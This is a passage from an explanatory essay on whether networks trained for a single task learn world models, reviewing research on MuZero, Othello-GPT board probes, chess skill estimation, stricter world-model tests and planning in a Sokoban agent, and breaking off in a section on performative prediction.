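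*What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?*, an essay from an online forum, makes this into a general argument. Suppose a network can store a limited number of situations, each with a good response, and that a response which works in one situation usually works in similar ones. The network can copy the nearest stored response as long as every new situation resembles a stored one. If most new situations are too different, copying fails, so training may favour a network that infers the state of its environment and computes a response to it. The essay presents this as one plausible solution, not the only one. Training could also fail to find it, leaving the network to perform badly on unfamiliar cases.

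Changing conditions make the table grow faster. If the 20 states can occur under ten kinds of road conditions, and the agent can see which kind it faces, the table needs 200 entries and holds 464 bits. But the full dynamics now have 199,000 free probabilities, so the minimum is an even smaller fraction of the whole than before. The ten conditions probably have a lot in common, which favours a model. A learner that finds the common rules can store them once, and may then cope with an eleventh condition.

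If the agent cannot see which conditions hold, it has to work them out. Nayebi's result about memory implies that it must also remember what it worked out in order to do well when different conditions call for opposite bets.

Other hidden facts have a similar effect. With five actions and four possible sensor readings at each step, there are about 10 trillion different histories after ten steps, far too many for a table. The standard compact substitute is a *belief*, which is a probability for each state the world might be in. To update a belief after acting, an agent needs to know where its action is likely to lead, and that knowledge is a world model. Hidden information can therefore make an agent need a world model as well as a state representation. However, a trained network might learn a cruder update that works only in the situations its task produces.

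Long horizons are a less obvious case, because by the theorem of Harwood and colleagues they don't increase the number of bits in the best policy. They do change what each entry depends on. For an agent that plans a whole day rather than a single step, the best first road depends on everything that could follow, so a closure across town may change which road is best. After such a closure, a learner that had stored only the long-run points for each action would need new experience to correct them, while a learner with a model could recalculate them. The model's advantage is greatest when horizons are long and conditions also change.

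### Models that are right about the score and wrong about the world

Limited memory also restricts how rich a model can be. A network too small to store every situation may be too small to store every detail of how its surroundings behave. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with limited capacity should devote it to whatever its planning will use.

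Planning of this kind relies on a *value function* v, which gives each state a number for how good it is to be there. One step of planning takes a state s and a policy, and computes the expected value of

r(s, A) + γ v(S′),

where A is the action the policy picks, r is the immediate reward, S′ is the next state and γ is a discount on the future. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of value functions, if this sum comes out the same in both models for every policy and value function in those sets. A planner that uses nothing outside the two sets can swap one model for the other without any effect on its decisions.

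Value-equivalent models can make very different predictions about what will happen. In the true model of the bridge, thirty vans cause a jam 60 per cent of the time and lose an average of 8.8 minutes each. In a false model, the bridge is never clear. Traffic crawls 80 per cent of the time, with a loss of 6 minutes, and jams 20 per cent of the time, with the usual loss of 20. The average loss is again 8.8 minutes, so a firm that cares only about minutes would never notice the error. But if the city used the false model to estimate how often the firm's vans cause a jam, it would get 20 per cent instead of 60.

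Having to answer that second question would also correct the model. With three possible outcomes, the average delay and the frequency of jams together determine all the probabilities. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that adding policies and value functions shrinks the set of acceptable models until only the true model is left. In the world with 20 states and 5 actions, getting one value function right for every action removes 100 of the 1,900 degrees of freedom, so determining the whole model would take 19 independent value functions. Planning for one task can involve more than one value function, since the estimates change as planning proceeds, so even a single reward may constrain a model a good deal.

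Grimm and colleagues also tested the narrower aim in three small environments. They gathered experience from random actions and trained models of restricted size, some to predict the next state as accurately as possible and others to get the planning calculations right. The models trained for planning led to better policies, and their advantage was especially large when the models were smallest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a model as misspecified in a way that suits the task, and says it stays correct about value even where it is wrong about observations. If training tends to produce models like these, a system can predict what it needs for one task very well and still have learned little that helps with a second.

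### What MuZero learned

MuZero, a program DeepMind described in 2020, is a good test because its designers gave it a model but trained that model only for the task. It plays Atari video games, as well as Go, chess and shogi, which it plays at a superhuman level. One network turns the current board or screen into an internal state. A second uses an internal state and a possible move to predict the reward and the next state. A third estimates the value of each state and which moves are promising. MuZero uses these networks to search through possible sequences of moves before it acts.

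MuZero's training compares its predicted rewards, values and moves with the results of actual play and of its search. The training score does not require the internal state to resemble the next board. Grimm and colleagues present MuZero as an application of value equivalence. A sequel, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), links a variant of MuZero's training score to a version of value equivalence that concerns the true long-run value of each policy.

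In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether the model achieves even this limited aim. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the player balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned. When the agents followed their own policies, the predictions were almost perfect over short horizons and got steadily worse over longer ones, though the researchers tested no horizon longer than the five or ten steps used in training.

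The predictions were worse for behaviour the agents did not favour. The team listed every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other two games, and ranked them by how likely the agent was to choose them. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the error in its predicted reward. Models from early in training also made inaccurate predictions about the better policies that the same agents later adopted in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps were too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

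These errors limited what the agents could discover by planning. MuZero's search normally favours the moves that its third network suggests. When the researchers made the search treat all moves alike, planning with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The same search did much better with a perfect simulator. The researchers conclude that the suggestions save time and also keep the search among moves whose outcomes the model predicts well. They speculate that the model helps MuZero mainly by giving it a richer way to represent values and policies, and less by letting it find new ones.

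All these tests changed the behaviour but kept the reward the same. A second task would usually change both, and the model never learned to predict the new reward. The study is therefore evidence that MuZero's model learned little beyond its original task that would be useful for another. However, the study measured only predicted rewards, and the model's internal states might contain information about the game that those predictions do not show.

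Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, looked for such facts by adding a network that turns MuZero's internal states back into pictures of the game. In Go on a small board and in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the pictures stayed accurate for several imagined moves but had blurred by the twentieth. Even then, they followed the real game well enough for the researchers to conclude that the model had learned the rules. In three Atari games, the imagined game stayed close to the real one for only about five steps, the number used in training, and in Breakout the ball was sometimes missing from the picture. The researchers found that MuZero could still play well, because planning corrected many of the model's errors, though a very large search could make its play worse.

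The board-game result is only limited evidence that one task can teach a program most of a small world, because the researchers trained the networks partly on how well the pictures matched the game. This rewarded the networks for keeping details in their internal states that MuZero's usual training would not reward. The addition made little overall difference to how well the programs played, perhaps because the details were already there or because they were of little use for winning. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Go is also a favourable case, since almost any stone may affect who wins, while much of an Atari screen has no effect on the score.

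### Rewards for exploring

MuZero's model was poor in situations that its own policy rarely reached, so an agent that tried more things should learn a broader model. Even developers who care about only one task sometimes have a reason to encourage this. When rewards are rare, an agent that acts almost at random may never find one. A bonus for exploring can help, such as extra points for reaching situations that the agent's model predicts badly. Training then rewards the agent partly for learning about the world.

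*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) compared 24 exploration rewards in agents built around an explicit world model. The agents first explored without any task influencing their behaviour or their model. The researchers then trained a policy for each task inside the finished model, without further practice in the real environment. On 25 tasks that involved controlling a simulated body, many of the methods matched agents trained on the task itself. In Craftax, a game of gathering materials and making tools, the best method reached 51 per cent of those agents' performance. Rewards based on curiosity, such as points for surprising results, produced the best models overall.

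Some practice on the task itself helped considerably. In Craftax, the best explorer scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps of practice, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. The latter needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. But the explorer had already used 5 million steps to explore, bringing its total to 5.5 million, so exploring first would have taken more steps for a developer with only this task. It would be worthwhile if several tasks could share the pretrained model, or if the reward were so rare that an agent starting from scratch made no progress.

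Even these models had gaps. In Craftax, policies trained for much longer inside a fixed model became worse at adapting to the real game. Keller and colleagues suggest that the model may have simulated familiar situations accurately but misrepresented the steps needed for further progress, so extra training fitted the policies more closely to what the model already covered.

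## Do networks trained on one prediction task model what produced their data?

MuZero's designers built in a component that learns a model of its environment. Most networks have no such component, so researchers who want to know whether a model forms anyway need a task whose true state they can check at every step. Board games are convenient for this. A network can train on written records of games without ever receiving a picture of the board, and researchers can then check whether its internal activations represent the board.

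### Othello from lists of moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used Othello, a two-player game with black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A player may place a disc only where it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Working out which moves are legal therefore requires knowing the discs' current colours, which may have changed several times since the discs were placed.

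The network, Othello-GPT, is a small transformer, the design behind most language models. It reads a game as a list of squares, such as D6 or C4, and outputs a probability for each square that might come next. Its vocabulary is the 60 squares that start empty. Nothing in the input indicates that the squares form a grid, that C4 is next to B4, or that discs have colours. The training score depends only on how much probability the network gives to the actual next move.

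Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves, and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 games by strong human players. They then checked whether the move each network rated most likely in new games was legal. The network trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, the one trained on human games 5.17 per cent, and an untrained network 93.29 per cent.

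There are far too many possible games to memorise, but Li and colleagues also tested directly for copying. They removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and trained a new network on 20 million of the remaining games. It chose illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time on sequences it could not have seen. Some test positions may still have occurred in training, because different sequences can lead to the same board. But the network receives only moves, so it would have had to work out that those sequences lead to the same position.

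### Reading the board

A transformer processes its input in layers. After each layer, Othello-GPT holds 512 numbers for each move in the game so far. Li and colleagues recorded these numbers, paired them with the true contents of the board, and trained a probe for each square to predict from the numbers whether that square was empty, black or white. They then tested the probes on positions not used to train them.

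A probe's accuracy can be misleading. Even a network with random settings preserves some trace of the moves it receives, so a probe can learn something from it. A powerful probe might also compute the board itself. Li and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on an untrained network and compared probes of different power. Their simplest probe was linear, meaning it only adds up the 512 numbers with fixed weights. Its error rate was at least 20 per cent of squares, barely better than the roughly 27 per cent for the untrained network. A slightly more powerful probe, with one extra layer, got only 1.7 per cent of squares wrong in the trained network and 26 per cent in the untrained one. That difference must come from training, because the probe had the same power in both cases. For the network trained on human games, the lowest error rate was 9.4 per cent.

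Later researchers found that the linear probe had failed because it was trained to classify discs as black or white, rather than as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The failure had suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained linear probes for player and opponent on their own copy of the network. These probes were right about 99.5 per cent of squares in the last three layers, while linear probes for black and white were right about 75 per cent.

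The network predicts moves for both players, and the rule for a legal move is the same for each, so it can treat them alike if it records discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. To turn that record into colours, a probe has to combine it with whose turn it is, because "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. A linear probe cannot do this, since a fixed weight on "mine" always counts towards the same colour. The network did store the board in a simple form, but one that suited its task better than the colours people use to describe the game.

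### Changing the board

A network can contain information that doesn't affect its output. Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT used its internal board by changing the board and watching the predictions. They gave the network part of a game, paused the computation at a middle layer, and adjusted that layer's numbers in small steps until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. Then they let the computation continue. Later layers still had access to information from earlier moves and partly restored the original disc, so the researchers repeated the change at every remaining layer.

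If the network uses the board, its predictions should now match the legal moves on the altered board, even though the list of moves in its input is unchanged. Li and colleagues tried this on 1,000 positions that can occur in play and 1,000 that cannot. For each, they counted the legal moves the network missed and the illegal ones it included. The network averaged 0.12 errors on the possible positions and 0.06 on the impossible ones. Without the intervention, its predictions had about 2.6 errors per position when compared with the altered board. The impossible positions are the more convincing test, because no training game could have contained them. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, later got almost perfect results with simpler edits based on linear probes.

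The same technique shows which squares affect a prediction. When Li and colleagues altered squares one at a time, the network trained on random games responded almost entirely to the squares that made a move legal. The network trained on human games also responded to many other squares, which makes sense if it was predicting good moves as well as legal ones.

Hazineh and colleagues trained a one-layer network that represented the board but did not use it to choose moves. The network predicted legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. A linear probe could read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of an eight-layer network, where the probe got about 91 per cent of squares right. But changing the represented board did not change the predicted moves to match. In the eight-layer network, such changes worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers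 they did not change the predictions to match, though probes were about as accurate there as anywhere. Hazineh and colleagues suspect that the network has finished using the board by those layers, and that late in the game, when few moves remain, it may rely on simpler regularities in the move list.

A probe alone is therefore weak evidence for the argument about general capability, because it shows only that someone could extract the board.

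### Seven more networks

Most of this work used small networks of one design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models, from GPT-2 to models with about 7 billion parameters. After training on the full set of random games, all seven chose illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time. So learning to predict legal moves from lists of moves does not depend on one design.

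Yuan and Søgaard's evidence about the models' internal workings is weaker than they suggest. They doubted probes because probes can pick up accidental correlations, so they compared the models with each other instead. For each of seven pairs of models, they looked for a mapping that aligned one model's internal numbers with the other's, then measured how similar the aligned sets were. The scores ranged from 69 to 97 per cent, where 100 means that the two sets point in exactly the same direction. Some of the highest scores came from a method that worked without information about which positions corresponded. Yuan and Søgaard conclude that the models learned similar features of the board.

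However, the models in this comparison had each trained on only 20,000 games, and the versions trained on random games still chose illegal moves between 24 and 38 per cent of the time. Some of the agreement between networks that had not mastered the rules may have come from simpler things, such as how far the game had progressed. Yuan and Søgaard's examples give a more direct sign that the networks represent a board. In these examples, the square whose internal description most resembled that of the predicted move was next to it on the real board.

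Two other results suggest that the models' learning was limited. After training on all the random games, their error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent when they had to produce two moves in a row. Two independent moves, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of error, would give a rate of only about 0.2 per cent. Models first trained on ordinary language also often did worse than the same designs trained from scratch. With 2 million random games, for example, prior language training raised GPT-2's error rate from 10.4 to 14.1 per cent, though it lowered LLaMA-2's from 10.2 to 7.6 per cent.

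### A chess network that estimates how good the players are

Nobody is trying to win a random game, so a network trained on random games has no players to model. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) instead trained two transformers on 16 million human chess games. They received each game as a string of characters and learned only to predict the next character. The larger network made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. In a sample of 100 games it played, every game had departed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so it was not reciting games it had seen.

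A linear probe on this network identified the contents of 99.6 per cent of squares, compared with 74.7 per cent for an untrained network. Karvonen then edited the network's internal board to delete a piece it was about to move. With the edit, 92 per cent of its moves were legal on a board that lacked the piece, compared with only about 41 per cent without the edit, because the unedited network usually moved the missing piece. The method is imprecise, as the edit also made the positions of some other pieces less distinct.

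The network had also learned something about the players' skill. Chess players have a rating, called Elo, based on their results. A probe trained to tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 was right 90.5 per cent of the time, compared with 69.3 per cent for an untrained network. The training text contained no ratings, but a player's skill helps predict their moves, because strong and weak players often move differently in the same position. Like the unit that tracked the mood of Amazon reviewers, this state representation formed because people produced the data.

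To show that the network used this estimate, Karvonen calculated the average difference between its internal numbers in games by strong and weak players, then added that difference to those numbers as the network played. From the normal starting position, this raised its win rate against the lowest level of Stockfish, a standard chess program, only from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent. Subtracting the difference cut the rate to 11.9 per cent. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding it raised the win rate from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent. Karvonen suggests that after a random opening, the network predicts the moves of a weak player because weak players are most likely to have reached such a poor position. If so, the network could play considerably better than it normally did, and testing its ordinary play would not have revealed this.

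The chess result supports the surplus link more directly than the Othello result does. The network was not trained to estimate players' strength, but such estimates could be useful for matching opponents or detecting cheats. However, this is still knowledge about chess games, and researchers had to train a probe to extract it.

In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025) looked for something more general than a board, namely which moves make later moves possible. Each layer of a transformer assigns weights that determine how much each earlier move contributes to the current prediction. The researchers used the last layer's weights to infer a graph of causes and effects for each game, and measured how clear each graph was. They trained a network on games that people had played to win and tested it on random legal games of Othello and chess.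 The network was more likely to predict a legal move when its graph was clear. This correlation fits the idea that the network follows the structure of the game, but some games may simply be easier, which would produce both clearer graphs and fewer errors. The method also assumes that one move's influence on another is linear.

### Why legal moves prove so little

High accuracy on the next move can be easy to achieve. Suppose two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000, until every column is full. A program that ignores the game and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show that a legal next move may be almost no evidence that a network tracks the state of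 the game.

They propose two stricter tests that look several moves ahead. The first, *compression*, checks whether the network treats sequences that lead to the same state as one, by allowing exactly the same continuations after each. The second, *distinction*, checks whether the network can tell apart two sequences that lead to different states, by finding a continuation that is possible after one but not the other. In the game with seven columns, the random program allows every continuation after every sequence, so it never finds a difference between two states and fails the distinction test completely.

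Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to routes in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and wrote each route as those two points and a list of directions such as north or east. The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the networks trained only on these sequences. One network trained on the shortest routes. Another trained on routes that would have been shortest if the streets had slightly different lengths, to imitate traffic. A third trained on routes that wandered at random.

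All three performed very well by the usual standards. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time between pairs of places that it had not seen together. A linear probe could usually read the current intersection from each network. The stricter tests gave a very different picture:

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection readable by probe | Same state treated alike | True differences found | Valid routes with 10% detours |
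|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random wandering | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The compression test is strict. It counts a continuation as allowed only if the network gives every step at least a 1 per cent chance, so a tiny difference near that threshold can cause a failure. But two other results do not depend on the threshold. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from routes that the wandering network generated. The map contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers above other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one. Occasional random mistakes in using an accurate map therefore cannot fully explain the network's errors.

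In the other test, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the network's turn with a random legal one and had the network continue from there. When each turn had a 1 per cent chance of being replaced, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99 to 69 per cent. Its training routes averaged just under 40 turns, so roughly a third of routes would include at least one detour. About the same share failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to cause an invalid route. The wandering network still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when half of its turns were replaced at random.

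The wandering network also had the most training data, 91 million routes compared with 2.9 million for the shortest-route network. But the traffic network was much larger than the shortest-route network and trained on 31 million routes, and it did no better. The variety of routes seems to have mattered more than their number. A delivery firm's logs would resemble the data that produced the fragile networks, because its drivers try to take the quickest road, so the logs would rarely show what happens on the others.

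Othello gave a similar result. The network that Li and colleagues trained on random games did well on both the compression and distinction tests, and it kept playing almost perfectly when Vafa and colleagues forced it to make moves it had not chosen. The network trained on human games did poorly on both tests and failed immediately after forced moves. So the strongest evidence for an internal board holds up under the stricter tests, but only for the network whose training data covered the game evenly.

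### Planets without Newton

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the *inductive bias probe*, which tests whether what a network has learned helps with other tasks. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to assume when it has only a few examples. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should use Newtonian quantities when it starts to learn a related task. Vafa and colleagues fine-tune a network on many small datasets whose answers depend only on the true state, and examine how it predicts the answers for other inputs.

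They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, from geometric patterns. Isaac Newton later explained those patterns with laws that apply to many other problems. One of them gives the force of gravity between two bodies as

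F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether their network had gone beyond Kepler.

For the general test, they created 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples, whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each task and compared it with a learner that received the true state. That learner gives related answers for similar states, but the network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

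They then gave the network the correct force at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system and asked it to predict the force at the rest, which it did badly. A simple method that used the true state did well with examples chosen in the same way. In a larger experiment with 10,000 simulated systems, they searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and none was close to Newton's. In one, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and not on distance at all. The same search found the correct law every time when applied to the predictions of a learner with access to the true state.

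Missing information about mass cannot explain the whole failure. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so the task may give the network no reason to learn that mass, even though the force on the planet depends on it. Vafa and colleagues partly avoided this problem in the solar-system test by scaling the forces within each orbit, which removes the effect of mass. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and let it see two answers from each orbit before it predicted the others. That network still did poorly, and its formula for the force fell off exponentially with distance.

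The result fits the earlier point that a model can score well while representing the world incorrectly. Kepler's patterns are enough to predict orbits, and training did not further reward the model for finding a deeper law behind them.

### The same test on a line and on Othello

Vafa and colleagues also used simpler worlds, where they could tell exactly when two histories lead to the same state. In one, a marker moves left, moves right or stays still on a line with up to five positions. In the other, the state is an Othello board. They created each small task by giving every state a random label, 0 or 1, and then fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled histories. Two measures are based on how often the network gives the same label to histories that share a state, and how often it gives different labels to histories whose states differ. Both run from 0, for a network that has learned nothing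 useful, to 1.

On the line with five positions, a transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.48 for treating the same state alike, compared with 0.27 for one that learned the small tasks from scratch. It scored slightly lower for telling states apart, at 0.68 compared with 0.74. Older designs that carry a running state from one move to the next did better, with the best scoring 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, the transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the same two measures, and the one without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict Othello moves apparently gave the transformer no advantage on new questions about the board and made it worse at telling boards apart.

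That last comparison may be too harsh. Because the labels are random, a perfect score requires a network to treat any two boards as unrelated, even if they differ by one disc. A network that stores the board square by square would naturally give similar answers for similar boards, which is sensible for most real questions. Vafa and colleagues also tried more natural tasks, such as predicting whether black or white has more discs and whether black has more of its discs in the top half. Networks that scored better on the probe tended to do better on these tasks too, so the scores seem to measure something relevant to transfer.

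Another experiment suggests that the networks had instead learned enough about the board to predict legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to report the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board frequently matched those on the real one. Networks of every design they tested were also more likely to confuse two boards with the same legal moves than two boards with different legal moves.

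This conflicts less than it seems to with the probes' 99.5 per cent accuracy on individual squares. If errors on different squares were independent, a probe with that accuracy would get all 64 squares right only about 73 per cent of the time. The errors can also easily fall on squares that don't affect the next move.

### Many local rules

In 2024 researchers studied how Othello-GPT computes its internal board and found rules tied to particular squares. For example, one unit becomes active if a player has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes the internal board towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule does not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It is sometimes wrong, and other rules then correct it in later layers.

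The network seems to find legal moves in a similar way. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a particular move legal. In three of the later layers, the researchers found units that respond almost perfectly to small groups of these patterns and together cover about three-quarters of them. Switching off such units usually made the corresponding move slightly less probable and barely changed other moves, although switching off units in the last layer had the opposite effect. The researchers' best guess was that the network relies on many independent rules, but they could not rule out that it also uses a single compact method.

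The design of a transformer may encourage this. A person can update the previous board after each move. A transformer works out each board through a fixed number of layers, and the early layers working on the next board can't use a result that appears only in later layers, so it has to reconstruct the position from partial results about earlier moves. This may help explain why designs with a running state did better on the line. The network was also large for such a simple game, so it had room for many special cases and little pressure to replace them with a general rule.

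### How a network can have the board and lack the game

The two bodies of evidence are compatible because a network can track a state without having rules that apply elsewhere. With enough local rules, it can represent the board accurately through almost any normal game, and editing that representation changes the moves it predicts, as Li and colleagues found. But no single part of the network has to contain the general rule that a line of trapped discs flips. Someone who knows that rule can apply it immediately to a ten-by-ten board, whereas a network with separate rules for A4 and B4 has none for squares it never encountered.

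Othello-GPT still counts as having a world model in the sense used here, at least for games like those it trained on. Someone could predict the effect of a possible move by adding it to the list, running the network and reading the resulting board with a probe. The orbit network also predicts how its world will change, although its task involves no actions. So the model link can hold while the surplus is small. Both networks can predict the changes that their training covered, but the orbit network has no usable representation of force, and networks trained on Othello gain little from their boards in learning something new from 100 examples.

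How much of a domain a network's world model covers depends heavily on the training data. Random games and random wandering produced the most coherent models, probably because they included many situations that a skilled player or driver would avoid. Skilled behaviour can also be easier to predict without understanding the rules. When Yuan and Søgaard trained their models from scratch on only 20,000 games, the models made fewer illegal moves on human games (5 to 18 per cent) than on random ones (24 to 38 per cent). Karvonen's chess network suggests that large amounts of human data may partly compensate, but reading and editing the board state inside the network does not show whether it would pass the compression test.

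Systems that train only on records of people doing one job well are less likely to become general by accident, because such records show the states that competent people reach and leave out most of the alternatives, which a planner with a different goal would need to know about. A firm that wanted a more reliable dispatching system might add simulated detours and random routes to its training data. The system would then have a better map of the city than its deliveries require.

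## Do systems learn to predict the effects of their own actions, and to model themselves?

The network that predicted orbits could not affect the planets, and Othello-GPT only completed lists of moves. A system that acts has more to predict, because its actions change what happens next. An agent that pushes a box, for example, may need to predict where the box will go and whether it will get stuck. If a system's outputs influence people, they also change the data it will later learn from, and the system might learn to predict these effects too. It might also represent itself as a program that people train, test and can switch off. All of these abilities could be called "knowing the effects of one's actions", but the evidence is strong for predicting what happens to the box and much weaker for the other two.

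### An agent with no planner

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares on a grid. The player cannot pull a box, so a single push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. An agent whose goals concern only the next step does not need a world model, but it would soon get stuck in Sokoban.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained an agent at DeepMind to play Sokoban using only reward. They gave it no model of the game and no procedure for searching through possible moves. The version that others later studied has three layers, which run three times before each move, and it carries its internal state from one move to the next. After a billion steps of practice, the agent solved 99 per cent of levels it had not seen. A rival design built to simulate future moves solved 84 per cent. The training levels had four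 boxes, but the agent did only slightly worse on levels with seven.

Guez and colleagues also tested whether the agent could use extra time. At the start of a level they overrode its moves for up to ten steps, so that the network kept computing while the board stayed the same. The delay improved performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 per cent. A fixed table of responses would gain nothing from a delay, so the network was probably working out its moves during play. But Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour alone, which can't show whether a network considers future consequences or follows a complicated rule of thumb that also takes several steps to finish.

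### Reading and editing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside an agent of the same design. They guessed that it would keep track of two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. For many squares, the agent will never do either. Both facts depend on what the agent does in the rest of the level.

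The researchers trained linear probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000. Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network holds for a single square. The probes predicted both facts far better than similar probes that were given the board itself, so the network had already done most of the computation needed to predict them.

Together, the predictions for all the squares looked like a plan, with connected paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the network first laid out a short route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the short route was not feasible. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, giving the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the plan they read from it predicted the agent's later actions more accurately.

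To check that the agent used this plan, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then edited the network's numbers to mark the squares on the short route as ones the agent would never enter, and to point the agent towards the long route. With edits to the last layer, the agent took the long route and still solved the level 98.8 per cent of the time. Similar edits to the planned route of a box worked 80.6 per cent of the time. Random edits of about the same size worked on average 28 per cent of the time for the agent's route and 4 per cent for the box's. Edits to earlier layers also worked, though less reliably for boxes.

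Bush and colleagues also examined snapshots of the agent from early in training. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once researchers could use the probes to decode a reasonably good plan, which suggests that the extra time helps by improving the plan.

### From a plan to a transition model

An agent could in principle have a plan, or list of future actions, without predicting what those actions do. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a probe could predict the agent's box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. But they found no sign that the network compared several plans and picked the one with the highest predicted value. They had low confidence in this negative result, and later work revised it.

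Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the calculation through the weights of the same network. For each direction, the network keeps several grids of numbers, with high values on squares from which a box will move that way. The weights carry a high value on to the next square in the direction of the push, because a box pushed right ends up one square further right, where the agent may be able to push it right again. Taufeeque and colleagues call this part of a learned transition model, because the weights encode where an action takes the box.

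Obstacles produce negative values, which stop a path from growing through a wall. The same weights then carry the negative values back along the path, which erases its last steps and lets another route emerge. If two routes for a box compete, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. When the researchers wiped the memory of the grids that hold these paths, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they wiped the remaining grids. They found the same kinds of weights in four other networks they trained separately.

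During training, the agent lost points for every step, yet Taufeeque and colleagues found no record of a route's length in the network's internal plan. The network still usually chooses short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner.

This is good evidence that reward for a single task can produce a partial model of what actions do. Such a model may be more general than Othello-GPT's square-by-square rules, because the Sokoban network applies the same weights at every square, so a rule learned in one corner applies everywhere. When the researchers strengthened the weights that extend paths, an agent trained on ten-by-ten boards solved a forty-by-forty level. But the designers had built in the shared weights, and the agent could still only push boxes. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

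### A recommender that changes tastes

Unlike a box that an agent pushes, people change in response to what a system does, and their later behaviour often becomes its training data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Most predictions about people that a business would pay for are performative. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) claims that all predictions about people are, which seems too strong, since a forecast that nobody sees or acts on doesn't affect the outcome.

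Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the data that results when a developer deploys a model with settings θ. A model's *performative risk* is its average error on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ measures the error on one example Z. The settings appear twice in this formula, because they determine both the predictions and the data. Ordinary training treats the data as given and adjusts only the predictions.

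They illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic fits a video site. Suppose the site predicts whether each visitor will click on a cookery or a football video. With no recommendations, home cooks choose cookery 70 per cent of the time. The site then shows more cookery to people who are predicted to like it, and their taste for cookery grows. For every 10 points by which the predicted chance of choosing cookery exceeds 50 per cent, the actual chance rises by 2 points. The same figures apply to football fans choosing football.

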